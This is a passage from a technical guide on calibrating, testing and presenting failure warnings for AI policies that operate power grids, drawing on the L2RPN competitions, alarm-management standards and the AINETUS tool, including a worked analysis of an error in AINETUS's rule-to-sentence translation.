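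With the costs in RTE's reward, a warning that is right 6% of the time is not worth sending, since the threshold is 14%. But a classifier like Lehna and colleagues' outputs a probability as well as a yes or no, so the system can warn only when the probability is high. It first has to correct the probability for the base rate. A classifier trained on data with equal numbers of failures and survivals learns that failures are common, and its outputs are far too high for normal operation. The correction uses odds, the probability of failure divided by the probability of survival:

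```
corrected odds = classifier's odds * (real odds of failure / odds in training)

with 1% of real moments and 50% of training data before a failure:

classifier 50%:  odds  1 * (1/99) = 0.010   corrected probability  1%
classifier 90%:  odds  9 * (1/99) = 0.091   corrected probability  8%
classifier 95%:  odds 19 * (1/99) = 0.192   corrected probability 16%
classifier 99%:  odds 99 * (1/99) = 1.000   corrected probability 50%
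```

A threshold of 14% on the corrected probability is the same as a threshold of about 94% on the classifier's original output. If engineers applied the 14% threshold to the original output, the system would send warnings for some states whose real probability of failure was below 0.2%.

The correction is only approximate for Lehna and colleagues' classifier, because their survival examples all came from moments of high line loading, and loading is lower at most ordinary moments. The safer method is to run the policy through many simulated weeks with a realistic number of failures, group the states by the classifier's output, and count how many in each group are followed by failure.

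### Choosing a threshold to fit the workload

The harm done by missed failures and false alarms is hard to estimate, so many engineers start from the number of warnings that staff can handle. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026) contrasts this capacity-matching threshold with "prediction-based" thresholds, such as one that catches 90% of failures or one that balances the harm from the two kinds of mistake. Unlike a capacity-matching threshold, a prediction-based threshold stays the same even if half the staff are away.

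To set a threshold, engineers run the warning system on simulated weeks that they didn't use for training, rank the scores, and choose the threshold that gives the number of warnings they want. *Optimal Stratified Allocation for Rare-Event Onset Forecasting in Dependent Sequences* (2026) does this for warnings about financial securities. It fixes a budget, such as one false alert per security per year, finds the matching threshold on validation data, and applies that threshold unchanged to the test data. The number of false alerts in the test can differ from the budget because the scores may be distributed differently in new data. Similarly, a grid company that sets its threshold using data from mild months could get far more warnings than it planned during a cold winter.

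Limiting the number of warnings reduces the workload but doesn't make the warnings more accurate. If only one failure happens in a year, a system that sends one warning a day will be wrong at least 364 times. *Partial VOROS* (2025), which uses hospital data, therefore considers both a limit on the number of alerts and a minimum precision. One of its methods picks the threshold that catches the most cases while meeting both limits. For a grid, the limits might be five warnings a day, with at least one in four correct. If no useful threshold meets both limits, the predictor isn't good enough yet.

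Setting the threshold at a percentile can hide the number of false alarms. Mahato and Ren set their robot monitor's threshold at the 95th percentile of its scores in a run with normal images, so about 5% of the steps in that run had to exceed it, however good the monitor was. With the same setting and 288 steps a day, a grid monitor's scores would exceed the threshold about 14 times on an ordinary day.

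### The attention budget in L2RPN

The alarm budget in the 2021 round of L2RPN is Marot and colleagues' model of the operator's attention:

```
after an alarm:   budget = budget - 1
otherwise:        budget rises by 1.5 per day, up to a maximum of 3

an alarm is possible only if the budget is at least 1
```

An agent with a full budget can send three alarms in quick succession, but then has to wait 16 hours for each new one. It can send at most 13 in a week.

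The budget models how a false alarm can make a later warning less effective. In one scenario, the runner-up in the competition sent its last alarm more than an hour before the failure and had no budget left for a timely one. The winner used its budget more carefully and had less than one unit left only 1.5% of the time, compared with 10% for the runner-up.

The best threshold therefore also depends on how much budget is left. When the budget is full, an alarm does little to limit later ones, because without it the budget would have no room to recover. When only one unit is left, an alarm may block a more important one later. If that risk is equivalent to losing 3 points on RTE's scale, the 14% threshold rises to (2 + 3)/14, or 36%.

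As a model of a person, the budget leaves out a lot:

- **Whether the alarm was right.** Every alarm costs one unit. In their general description of trust, Marot and colleagues suggest that a relevant warning should strengthen the relationship between operator and agent and an irrelevant one weaken it, but the budget in the competition doesn't work this way.
- **What else the operator is doing.** The budget recovers at the same rate on a quiet night as during a storm, when the operator may already be on the telephone to several power stations.
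- **Shift changes.** A new operator arrives with fresh attention but may not know about the earlier warnings.
- **How serious the warning is.** An agent with 0.9 units left can't send an alarm even if it is certain of a blackout.

The last of these would be unacceptable in a real control room. A company could still use a budget to limit doubtful warnings, as long as the most serious ones always get through. The values of 1.5 and 3 were chosen for a competition, and a company would need to find its own by watching how its operators cope with the warnings.

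### Alarm rates in the process industries

Refineries and chemical plants have dealt with excessive alarms for decades, and three documents set out how to manage them: ISA-18.2, an American standard, IEC 62682, an international one, and EEMUA 191, a guide from an association of equipment users. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) combines their recommendations:

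| Measure, for each operator's console | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms in ten minutes | About 1 | More than 2 |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | Less than 1% | More than 2.5% |

An alarm flood starts when an operator gets more than ten alarms in ten minutes and ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. ISA's *Management of Alarm Systems for the Process Industries* (2016) is still current, but IEC (2022) and EEMUA (2024) have updated their alarm management documents since the Safety Centre's summary or its sources were published, so a company should check the figures against the new editions.

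The target of one alarm in ten minutes is based on the Safety Centre's estimate that an operator needs ten minutes on average to assess the situation, correct it and see the plant recover. The alarm rates in ISA-18.2 similarly reflect the time an operator needs to detect, diagnose and respond to an alarm, then check that the response worked, according to a passage reproduced in exida's *Evaluating Alarm System Performance in a Multi-Operator Control Room*.

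The evidence for the exact numbers is weaker. VanCamp, a voting member of the ISA-18.2 committee, writes in *Alarm Management By the Numbers* that they rest largely on the practical experience of companies on the committees and need more research on human performance.

Experiments at Louisiana State University suggest that operators can handle more alarms than the limits allow, at least when the alarms are simple. According to Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?*, students using a pipeline simulator responded just as quickly at ten alarms in ten minutes as at one, and slowed down only at 20. Working refinery and pipeline operators then spent an hour handling 15 to 30 alarms every ten minutes. They took 19 to 26 seconds per alarm, and alarms began to queue at 30. But the participants had nothing else to do, and according to the article, an alarm rate means little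 unless you know what other work the operator has.

These rates are a poor guide to how many failure warnings a grid operator can handle. VanCamp gives 12 alarms an hour, or 288 a day, as the most an operator can manage over the long term. A system that warned at every five-minute step would exactly meet this limit, but its warnings would give the operator no useful information. The predictor with 6% precision would be well within the limit, at 40 warnings a day.

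The standards can allow such high rates because they define an alarm as something that needs a response, and companies are supposed to remove alarms that don't before counting the rest. Most of the predictor's 40 warnings would need no response, but the operator would have to study each one to find out. At ten minutes each, that would take nearly seven hours a day. A failure warning is also harder to assess than a pressure alarm, because the operator has to think about what the policy might do wrong in the next half hour.

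A limit on working time is easier to transfer. One of exida's customers aimed for operators to spend 10% of their time on alarms in a good system and 4% in an excellent one. If each warning takes ten minutes to handle, 10% allows about 14 warnings in 24 hours and 4% allows about six. These limits cover all of the operator's alarms, so the warning system could use only part of them. The L2RPN budget of 1.5 alarms a day would take about 1% of the operator's time, which seems a more reasonable starting point than 288 a day.

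Daily averages can also hide bad periods. *EEMUA 191 Implications of Revision 3 on KPIs* explains that under the guide's third edition, plants use the average alarm rate only for normal operation. For upsets, they take the alarm rate in the worst ten minutes of each day and average it over a month. A grid company should do something similar, because failure warnings tend to appear when lines are overloaded and the operator's other alarms are going off.

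### Persistence rules and cooldowns

When a probability hovers around the threshold, a simple rule can send several warnings about one problem. Process plants call this a chattering alarm. VanCamp lists three standard remedies: a delay before the alarm starts, a delay before it ends, and a deadband, which means that the alarm starts at one level and ends only at a lower one. With a threshold of 0.14:

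```
step:          1     2     3     4     5     6     7     8
probability:  0.12  0.16  0.13  0.15  0.17  0.13  0.15  0.12

no extra rule:                    three warnings, from steps 2, 4 and 7
two steps in a row above 0.14:    one warning, from step 5
deadband, ends only below 0.10:   one warning, from step 2 onwards
```

A persistence rule, such as requiring two steps in a row, removes brief false alarms, but here it delays the warning by 15 minutes. Marot and colleagues consider an alarm useless in the last ten minutes before a failure, so on a grid even one extra step can make a warning too late to be useful. The deadband avoids this delay, but it makes brief false alarms last longer instead of removing them.

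Neighbouring grid states are so alike that a predictor that is wrong about one is usually wrong about the next. Requiring two warnings in a row would therefore help much less than if the predictor's mistakes at neighbouring steps were independent. With independent mistakes, the requirement would cut false alarms from 13% of ordinary moments to 1.7% (0.13 × 0.13) and still catch 76% of the moments before a failure, raising precision from 6% to 31%. Engineers can measure the real improvement only on complete simulated weeks.

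A cooldown stops the system from repeating a warning too soon. The winner of the 2021 competition waited at least three steps between alarms, and the runner-up waited at least five. In the AINETUS sample run, a five-step cooldown would have removed the second alert about line 41_48_131, which came four steps after the first and added nothing new.

Mahato and Ren combined both kinds of rule. Their monitor started a warning after two consecutive steps above the threshold, kept it active for three steps, and then stayed silent for five. With normal images, it produced an average of 3.32 warnings per run, despite its AUROC of 0.972. Some of these may have been correct, because the robot often failed with normal images too. The count also comes from the same runs Mahato and Ren used to set the threshold, so it isn't an independent estimate of the false alarm rate.

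On a grid with five-minute steps, the same settings would allow at most one new warning every 40 minutes, or 36 a day, only slightly fewer than the 40 in the base-rate example. They would also block new warnings for 25 minutes after each one, long enough for a different line to fail and start a cascade. A cooldown on a grid should therefore apply to each line separately and end early if the probability rises sharply.

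Rules like these change how engineers count warnings. *Optimal Stratified Allocation* merges alerts for the same security within five days into one cluster and counts the cluster as a single false alert if nothing follows. The 40 warnings a day could be 40 separate interruptions, or four long episodes in each of which the predictor gave the same wrong answer ten times. Precision per five-minute step is the same in both cases, but operators would find the four episodes much easier to handle.

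### Graded warnings

A system can use several thresholds, with a more intrusive warning at each higher level. The cost formula applies to each level separately. If a missed failure costs 12 points and a false entry in a quiet list costs 0.5, the threshold for the list is 4%. If a false audible alarm also costs 12 points, because the operator drops other work and starts calling power stations, the threshold for the alarm is 50%.

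The process standards recommend that about 80% of alarms have low priority, 15% medium and 5% high. In the experiments at Louisiana State University, as the alarm rate rose, operators responded to high-priority and medium-priority alarms about as quickly as before and spent less time on low-priority ones. A warning system that marks most warnings as urgent would lose this benefit.

The level can also depend on how many signs of trouble the system detects. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) uses two scores for a robot, one for unfamiliar observations and one for uncertainty about its next action. When the monitor warned only if both scores exceeded their thresholds, it predicted 91% of failures and raised far fewer false alarms than when either score was enough. Warning on either score caught more failures and did so earlier, which may be better if a failure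 could injure someone.

The AINETUS alert in the sample run needs both high line loading and an unfamiliar situation, so it could miss a failure in a familiar one. With graded warnings, either sign alone could put the situation on the operator's list, and both together could sound an alarm. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* has a similar rule that escalates an alert just below the threshold if the uncertainty is high. On a grid, this rule would need its own limit on escalations, because an unusual but harmless day could otherwise escalate dozens of borderline cases at once.

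## Testing the warnings before they are used

After choosing the threshold and the rules for repeated warnings, engineers can test the complete warning system in simulation. They should write down what they will count before running the test, because a system with many adjustable settings will look good on some measure, and they may be tempted to pick that measure after seeing the results.

### A test plan

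1. Freeze the policy, the predictor, the threshold and the cooldown rules. Any later change needs a new test.
2. Run the policy through simulated weeks that played no part in training the predictor or choosing the threshold. Let the policy carry on after each warning, as if nobody had reacted.
3. Repeat the test in conditions that differ from training, such as a changed topology or heavier demand, and with faulty measurements.
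4. Compare the warning system with cheap alternatives on the same weeks, such as an alarm for every overload, or the same number of alarms at random times.

| Measure | How to count it |
|---|---|
| Missed failures | Failures with no warning in the useful time window, divided by all failures |
| Precision | Warnings that a failure follows within the window, divided by all warnings |
| Lead time | Minutes between the warning and the failure, listed for every failure |
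| Location | Share of correct warnings that name the line or area where the failure starts |
| Type of failure | Missed failures, counted separately for each type |

The table omits accuracy, the share of moments that the system judges correctly, because a system that never warns is right nearly all the time when failures are rare. *Operational early warning of thunderstorm-driven power outages from open data* (2025) focuses on hits, misses and false alarms partly because most of the values it predicts are zero.

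Separate results for each type of failure matter because an average can hide a type that the warning system always misses. Suppose a policy fails 100 times, 90 times through slow overloads and 10 times through sudden cascades. If the system misses 9 of the slow failures and all 10 of the sudden ones, it misses 19% overall. That may look acceptable, even though the operator got no warning of any sudden cascade. Lehna and colleagues sorted failures into five groups, which could serve as the types.

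Testers check contingency warnings by removing the line in simulation, and they should also remove lines that have no warning. The AINETUS live test simulates a line loss only after a quick rule has flagged the situation, so it can catch false alarms but not failures that the rule missed.

New weeks from the same simulator are also a fairly easy test, because they resemble the training weeks. *FLARE* (2026) tests language models that restore power on local distribution lines. After freezing the benchmark, the researchers added cases with changes in topology, local generation and loading. They found no consistent effect on the quality of the models' decisions, but note that this doesn't prove the models are robust to other changes. They also removed parts of the models' interface, and removing the memory made one small model much worse but hardly affected the other four. A company should therefore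 test its warning system with its own policy, since results from another policy may not carry over.

### The 2021 competition

The most detailed results on failure warnings for grid policies come from the 2021 round of L2RPN, which Marot and colleagues organised. It had 100 participants, whose agents had to run a 36-substation grid and send an alarm when they were likely to fail. The alarm had to name which of three areas the trouble would start in.

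According to the competition's web page, CodaLab's *L2RPN ICAPS 2021* (2021), contestants could try their agents on a validation dataset, and the organisers then ran each contestant's last working version once on a private test dataset. RTE's *Source code for grid2op.utils.icaps_2021_scores* recommends that anyone using the scoring program use a separate validation set and fix the random seeds so that others can repeat the test.

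The private test had 24 scenarios of one week each. As noted earlier, alarms were valid 10 to 60 minutes before a failure and ideal at 35. Each week received an alarm score:

- 100 points if the agent completed the week, however many alarms it sent.
- Up to 100 points if the agent failed after a valid alarm, depending on the timing and the area.
- A penalty of 200 points if the grid blacked out without a valid alarm.

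The alarm score made up 30% of the total, and the cost of running the grid made up the rest.

| | Winner | Runner-up |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks completed | 16 of 24 | 16 of 24 |
| Failures with a valid alarm | 5 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Alarms per day | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Alarm score | 51.94 | 31.17 |
| Total score | 57.45 | 47.63 |

With only eight failures each, the difference between five and four valid warnings means very little. The 95% confidence interval for the winner's 63% runs from about 24% to 91%. A tester needs about 90 failures to measure such a rate to within 10 percentage points. Collecting them is easy for a policy that fails in a third of its weeks, since it takes 270 simulated weeks, but a policy that fails in 1% of its weeks requires 9,000.

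The alarm score also mixes the quality of the warnings with the quality of the policy. An agent that completed 20 of the 24 weeks and never sent an alarm would score 50, almost as much as the winner. This made sense for a competition between complete agents. A company with a fixed policy should change only the warning system between tests, so that any difference in results comes from the warnings.

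Marot and colleagues list the alarm score for every failed week. Adding 100 points for each completed week gives averages of 55.4 and 41.1, higher than the 51.94 and 31.17 on the leaderboard. The list may come from a separate run, but the paper doesn't explain the difference.

### The timing formula

The paper prints a linear formula for the timing score, but the scores in its table fit a quadratic one. With *d* as the distance from the ideal time in five-minute steps:

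```
printed in the paper:   100 * (1 - d / 5)     * area factor
fits the table:         100 * (1 - (d / 5)^2) * area factor

area factor = 1 for the right area, about 2/3 otherwise
```

An alarm one step off the ideal, in the wrong area, should score about 53 under the printed formula. The table gives it 64.

| Alarm before the failure (wrong area) | Linear formula | Quadratic formula | Score in the paper |
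|---|---|---|---|
| 35 minutes | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| 40 minutes | 53.3 | 64 | 64 |
| 45 minutes | 40 | 56 | 56 |
| 20 minutes | 26.7 | 42.7 | 42.7 |
| 15 minutes | 13.3 | 24 | 24 |

RTE's *Source code for grid2op.Reward.alarmReward* confirms that the simulator uses a quadratic formula. The journal version that Marot and colleagues published in 2022 still has the linear formula next to the same table. Anyone comparing a new warning system with these results should use the quadratic formula, because the linear one would make the new system look worse than it is.

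### Lead time and location

The alarm times show how much the results depend on the ten-minute limit. For all three failures the winner missed, and three of the four the runner-up missed, the best alarm came exactly two steps, or ten minutes, before the blackout. The runner-up's fourth missed failure had an alarm 75 minutes ahead, which was too early. The paper doesn't make clear whether exactly ten minutes should count, but in RTE's code an alarm on the edge of the window gets the same penalty as no alarm.

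With a five-minute limit, the winner would have warned of all eight failures and the runner-up of seven. Listing every lead time is therefore better than reporting a single detection rate.

The simulator's settings probably explain why so many alarms came exactly ten minutes ahead. According to *Trustworthy, robust and adaptable AI assistant for grid operations* (Marot, 2022), agents in these competitions have two steps to react to congestion. The late alarms probably went out when an overload appeared, and the grid collapsed two steps later. On a real grid with slower protection equipment, the same alarms might leave operators more time.

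Marot and colleagues' description of the failures also shows why results by type of failure are useful. In two of the weeks, the grid failed near the end of a long line outage, and both agents sent an alarm 35 to 45 minutes ahead. The late alarms often came just after the simulator disconnected an important high-voltage line. The agents were much less able to warn about sudden problems than about ones that developed slowly.

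The alarms were poor at naming the area. Only one of the nine valid alarms received the full score for location, although picking one of the three areas at random would have been right about three times. RTE's code gives no credit for location when an alarm names more than one area, so the other eight named either the wrong area or more than one. An operator who trusted these alarms could have spent the next half hour studying the wrong part of the grid.

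### Estimating the winner's precision

Marot and colleagues don't report how many alarms were false, but their figures are enough for a rough estimate. The following is a calculation from the paper, not a published result:

```
completed weeks:   16 * 2,016 steps            = 32,256 steps
failed weeks:      8 weeks, up to the failure  =  5,871 steps
total:             38,127 steps / 288 per day  =    132 days

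alarms:            132 days * 0.63 per day     =     83
failures with a valid alarm:                          5
precision:         5 / 83                      =     6%
```

About 78 of the winner's 83 alarms were false, or one every 1.7 days. The same calculation for the runner-up gives 106 alarms and a precision of about 4%.

The estimate depends on three assumptions:

- The 0.63 alarms a day is an average over all simulated days, including the completed weeks.
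- Each of the five failures had only one valid alarm before it. The attention budget allows at most three in such a short time, which would raise the precision to 18%.
- The three alarms that came exactly ten minutes ahead count as false. Counting them as correct gives 10%.

An alarm counted as false in this calculation may still have been reasonable. The winner sent alarms when it could find no sequence of actions to relieve an overload, so the grid may have been in real danger and survived by luck. The paper doesn't report how often this happened.

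Most of the winner's alarms were false, but the 6% that were right is about 30 times the rate expected from random alarms. Excluding its two edges, the valid period before each failure covers nine steps, so the eight failures have 72 valid steps among 38,127. An alarm at a random moment would therefore be right about 0.2% of the time.

Accuracy can also be badly misleading, because it ranks the competition's best warning system below one that never sends an alarm. Suppose a tester checks at every step whether the system was right to send an alarm or not. A system that never sends one is wrong only in the 72 valid steps, so its accuracy is 99.8%. The winner sends a false alarm in 78 steps and no alarm in 67 of the valid steps, so its accuracy is 99.6%.

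### The 2023 competition

In the 2023 round, each alert named a line whose loss the agent would probably not survive. At the energy and meteorology conference ICEM (2023), RTE said the agents had to avoid blackouts by managing overloads and send alerts when closer supervision was needed.

RTE doesn't seem to have published a report on the results. The scores below come from Artelys, the winning company, and the weights come from RTE's scoring program (2023). Applying the weights to the scores gives Artelys' totals, so the two sources agree.

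| Participant | Total | Operation (60%) | Renewables (15%) | Assistant (25%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artelys | 64.96 | 61.52 | 85.1 | 61.13 |
| Second | 64.11 | 61.93 | 98.1 | 48.97 |
| Third | 60.82 | 59.44 | 90.14 | 46.55 |

The assistant score, which measures the alerts, decided the competition. Without it, the second contestant would have beaten Artelys by 69.2 to 66.2.

Artelys' agent scored 61.13 on a scale that runs down to -300, so the score is not the percentage of its failures that it predicted. Very different records can also produce the same score. Suppose two agents each face 20 line losses and have one blackout, and are scored with Grid2Op's default points for alerts. If the first sends six false alerts and warns of the blackout, while the second sends no alerts and misses the blackout, both get 9 points. A grid company choosing an agent should therefore ask for the counts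 of missed failures and false alerts behind any combined score.

The scoring program also ignores some failures. According to RTE, a blackout earns no points and no penalty if the simulator hasn't disconnected a line in the previous 12 steps. If a wrong demand forecast caused such a blackout, the agent would lose no points for failing to warn the operator. A company that expects this kind of failure needs to test for it separately.

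A later experiment suggests that the assistant score still depends heavily on how well the agent runs the grid. *Multi-Agent System Improved from L2RPN2023 Challenge Victory* uses 208 one-week scenarios from the 2023 data to compare three ways of coordinating an agent's actions.

| Coordination | Weeks completed | Assistant score |
|---|---|---|
| Each area acts independently | 135 of 208 | 35.07 |
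| One agent for the whole grid | 149 of 208 | 42.94 |
| Areas act in sequence | 150 of 208 | 44.61 |

The assistant score rises with the number of completed weeks. Better alerts may partly explain this, but an agent also gets more points for surviving more line losses without sending an alert. These scores can't be compared directly with the competition's, because the scenarios are different and the article doesn't say whether the system had trained on them.

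### Tests with disturbed measurements

Both competitions gave the agents correct measurements. A real warning system will sometimes receive wrong ones, and Tjhay and colleagues provide a way to test what happens then. They tested a policy on a 14-substation grid without a warning system, but their three kinds of disturbance would also work for testing one.

One in five random faults sets a measurement to zero, and the rest multiply it by a random factor. The trained attacker can also set measurements to zero or to a very large number. The small deliberate errors stay within 10% of the true value because earlier research found that the standard consistency check on grid measurements can't detect errors of that size. *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* also notes that false data can get past the usual anomaly detection in grid control systems, so a tester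 can't assume that another program will remove the bad data first.

Tjhay and colleagues counted how often each disturbance changed the policy's recommendation and scored how similar the new recommendation was to the original, on a scale where 1 means identical.

| Disturbance | Changed recommendations per 1,000 steps | Similarity to the original | Survival compared with normal |
|---|---|---|---|
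| Random faults, 20% chance per step | 6.1 | 0.005 | About 95% |
| Random faults, 80% chance per step | 26.6 | 0.004 | Above 90% |
| Small deliberate errors | 1.7 | 0.240 | Above 90% |
| Trained attacker | 53.4 | 0.025 | Below 30% |

Random faults led to recommendations that had almost nothing in common with the originals, yet the grid usually survived. Recommendations changed by the attacker were slightly closer to the originals but did far more damage. The labels used to train or judge the warning system should therefore depend on what happens to the grid, not on whether the recommendation changed.

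To test a warning system this way, engineers can run each simulated week twice with the same random seeds:

1. Run the week with correct measurements, and record any failure and all warnings.
2. Run it again with disturbed measurements, which go to both the policy and the warning system.
3. Look at the weeks that fail only in the second run, and count how many had a timely warning.
4. Look at the weeks that survive both runs, and count how many extra false alarms the disturbance caused.

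In the second step, giving the warning system clean data would make the results look too good, unless the system will have independent measurements in the control room.

The second run should continue after the disturbance ends. In one of Tjhay and colleagues' examples, the policy's reward declined for about 16 hours and took another nine to recover. A test that stopped after an hour would miss most of that. They also found that, under the small deliberate errors, the power line flows and the demand at one substation were the measurements most likely to change the recommendation. Engineers could find the equivalent measurements on their own grid and test faults in those first.

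### Whether the operator prevents the failure

None of the simulated tests described here shows whether a person who receives the warning would prevent the failure. In the competitions, an alarm changed neither the grid nor the agent's behaviour, and the organisers checked afterwards whether it had come at the right time. A valid alarm 35 minutes before a blackout is useful only if the operator can find a solution that the agent couldn't.

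A false alarm can also do harm if the operator steps in and disrupts something the policy would have handled. In 2021, the winner warned about five failures and raised 78 false alarms. If operators could have prevented half of those failures, they would have prevented 2.5 blackouts. But if they had also reacted to every false alarm and caused a blackout in just over 3% of those cases, they would have caused as many blackouts as they prevented. Neither rate comes from a study, and simulated alarms alone are not enough to calculate them.

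*Multi-Agent System Improved from L2RPN2023 Challenge Victory* proposes starting with "shadow mode", in which the AI runs alongside normal operations without controlling anything. This would be a good way to count warnings under real weather and with real measurement faults. But the operators would be running the grid themselves, so engineers would still have to simulate following the policy's recommendations to find out whether they would have failed.

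To measure how warnings affect operators, a company has to give them the same scenarios in a training simulator with and without warnings. This is difficult to do on a large scale. TenneT had eight senior operators using GridOptions when Viebahn and colleagues tested it. If eight operators each handled ten scenarios, half of them with warnings, there would be 40 runs of each kind. A drop from 20 blackouts without warnings to 12 with them would not be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

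## What the warning should tell the operator

An operator who gets a warning has to decide quickly whether to drop other work. To support that decision, a warning should cover seven things:

| Item | What to state | Where the system can get it |
|---|---|---|
| What may fail | The event, such as a blackout or an automatic disconnection | The definition of failure behind the training labels |
| Where | The line or substation, by the name operators use | The simulation and a list of names |
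| Under which condition | Whether the warning applies now or only if the grid loses a certain line | The type of warning |
| How soon | The expected time to the failure, and when the warning expires | The simulation |
| How likely | A probability or level that engineers have checked against simulated outcomes | The calibrated predictor |
| Why | The evidence, such as a line that would overload | The simulation |
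| What to check first | One measurement, forecast or alternative action | A list that engineers and operators agree in advance |

A warning can easily identify equipment by a label that operators don't use. Wenskovitch, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Operator Insights and Usability Evaluation of Machine Learning Assistance for Power Grid*, tested an AI tool with one participant in a simulated control room at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. The tool identified equipment by bus number, but operators know substations by name, so they would have to convert each recommendation before acting on it. The developers hadn't thought of this. AINETUS has a similar problem, because an operator is unlikely to know a line as 41_48_131.

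A warning should also lead with something the operator doesn't already know. *Employing Eye Trackers to Reduce Nuisance Alarms* (Herdt, Hildebrandt and colleagues, 2025) starts from the idea that an alarm the operator already expects carries little information and becomes a nuisance. On a grid, the operator can usually see an overload on another screen, so the warning should lead with the fact that the policy has no remedy for it.

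### A poor and a good warning for the same event

Suppose two parallel lines connect Northfield and Eastbrook, and each carries 59% of its limit. If one trips, the other will carry 118%, and the policy has no action that relieves it. A poor warning, in the style of the AINETUS output, might look like this:

```
FAILURE PREDICTED: 12_17_44
max rho >= 0.55, epistemic uncertainty >= 0.79
```

A good warning for the same event might look like this:

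```
CONTINGENCY WARNING              14:35, valid until 15:35
Line Northfield-Eastbrook 2 (now in service)

If this line trips, the AI will probably not prevent
a blackout around Eastbrook.

How soon:     15 to 40 minutes after the line trips
How likely:   blackout in 14 of 20 simulated line losses
Why:          line Northfield-Eastbrook 1 would go from 59%
              to 118% of its limit, and none of the AI's
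              actions brought it below 100%
Check first:  can Eastbrook power station raise its output?
```

The poor warning leaves out the condition, so an operator could think that the line has already tripped or that a blackout is coming. It also gives the thresholds that triggered the alert, which are little help to an operator who cannot measure epistemic uncertainty.

Even the good warning could mislead if the display shortened "14 of 20 simulated line losses" to "70%". That figure is the chance of a blackout *if the line trips*. The chance of this blackout within the hour is about 0.3%, at the 2021 competition's rate of about one loss per line every 240 hours.

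The good warning is also long, and nobody will read all of it during an alarm flood. The first few lines have to make sense alone, and the display can hide the rest until the operator asks for it. A recommendation warning can be shorter because it has no line loss to explain. It should name the recommended action and give the reason to doubt it.

### How AINETUS writes its rules

AINETUS uses two language models to turn its predictions into something an operator can read:

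1. The first model writes a rule for each monitored line. The rule is a short piece of Python code that compares grid measurements, forecasts and the two uncertainties with thresholds, and returns 1 for failure or 0 for stable operation.
2. The second model criticises the rule on the basis of its false alarms and missed failures. The program logs the changes and the reasons for them.
3. The program repeats the process with different random seeds and different temperatures (a setting that controls how much a language model's output varies), and keeps the best rule for each line.
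4. A parser, which is an ordinary program that analyses the structure of code, converts the chosen rule into an English sentence. Each route through the rule that ends in failure becomes a separate "or if" clause.

The language models do their work beforehand, so they can't invent a new explanation during an emergency. Using a parser for the last step also seems wise. Terra, Ahmed and colleagues tried three language models for a similar step, describing in words when a policy takes each action (*Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy*, 2026). The models left out some of the information and described the data inaccurately, so the researchers used a fixed template instead.

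When a program tests many rules and picks the best, the chosen rule tends to look better than it is. Suppose 50 candidate rules all miss 20% of failures in the long run, and the program tests each on 100 failures. If their mistakes are unrelated, the best candidate will typically seem to miss only about 11%. The chosen rule, like the rest of the warning system, therefore needs to be tested on unseen weeks.

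### An error in the published example

The AINETUS documentation shows one rule next to its English translation, and the two don't match. The rule, for line 34_35_110, is equivalent to this:

```
L = highest line loading now
u = epistemic uncertainty now
Q = forecast reactive load in one hour (MVAr)
G = average uncertainty about generation

failure if   G <= 0.3434
       and   (   (L >= 0.65  and  u >= 0.7891)
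              or (L <  0.65  and  Q >= 155.5429) )
```

Reactive load is demand for power that flows back and forth without doing useful work but still uses line capacity and affects voltage.

The most serious mistake in the sentence is that the inequality for epistemic uncertainty is reversed. The rule predicts failure when *u* is at least 0.7891, but the sentence has "<= 0.79". An operator who relied on the sentence would think the policy is at risk of failing in familiar situations, rather than unfamiliar ones.

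The sentence also omits the condition that the second route applies only when line loading is below 0.65, and it rounds the thresholds. Neither problem goes away when the sign is corrected, as these test states show (with *G* at 0.30 throughout):

| L | u | Q | Rule | Published sentence | Sentence with the sign corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.85 | 150 | Failure | Stable | Failure |
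| 0.70 | 0.50 | 150 | Stable | Failure | Stable |
| 0.70 | 0.50 | 160 | Stable | Failure | Failure |
| 0.70 | 0.7895 | 150 | Failure | Failure | Stable |
| 0.60 | 0.50 | 160 | Failure | Failure | Failure |

The third row comes from the missing condition and the fourth from rounding. The published sentence is right in the fourth row only because its wrong sign happens to cancel the rounding error.

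The program predicts failures with the rule, so a wrong sentence doesn't change which alerts appear. But the program also prints all the sentences at startup as operating guidelines, and an operator who learned a wrong one would expect failures in the wrong situations.

The wrong sign may be a documentation error, since the sample sentences for line 41_48_131 have the correct sign. The missing condition looks more like a fault in the parser. In the code, the second route begins with "else", so the condition that loading is below 0.65 is never written out, and a parser that collects only written conditions would miss it. This kind of omission is sometimes harmless. One sentence for line 41_48_131 predicts failure whenever loading reaches 0.82, so limiting the other route to loadings below 0.82 would not change the prediction.

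The error was still there in May 2026. A later release may have fixed it, so anyone who installs the program should check the sentences in their own copy.

### Testing that a sentence matches its rule

Engineers can catch all three mistakes automatically:

1. Round the thresholds in the rule first, then measure the rounded rule's false alarms and missed failures again. The sentence can then give exactly the numbers that the program uses.
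2. For each threshold, pick a value just below it, one exactly on it and one just above it. Four thresholds with three values each give 81 test states.
3. Convert the sentence back into a rule, using a different program from the one that wrote it. A shared program could make the same mistake in both directions.
4. Compare the two rules on every test state, and don't release the sentence if they disagree on any of them.
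5. Show operators the sentence and a few of the states, and ask whether the system would warn. A sentence can be correct and still be too complicated to follow.

The test needs repeating whenever the rule or the parser changes.

Terra and colleagues also turn their explanations back into rules, but they compare those rules with the policy's recorded actions. They count how many recorded states no explanation covers, and how often the same condition appears under two different actions. For failure warnings, the equivalent is to compare the rule with simulated outcomes, because a sentence that matches its rule is of little use if the rule misses most failures.

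### Whether a good rule gives the cause

A rule can predict failures well without showing what causes them. For example, in a familiar situation with *u* at 0.50, *Q* at 160 and *G* at 0.30, the rule for line 34_35_110 predicts failure when the loading of the most heavily loaded line is 0.64. If that loading rises to 0.66, the rule predicts stable operation.

An operator who reduced the loading from 0.66 to 0.64 would therefore make a warning appear, and might conclude that the change had made things worse. More likely, 0.65 roughly separates two kinds of situation in the training data, each with different signs of trouble. The upper limit on *G* doesn't reliably indicate causes either. Terra and colleagues warn of a similar misunderstanding. Their explanations describe correlations between conditions and actions, but a reader may assume that the same action always follows the same condition.

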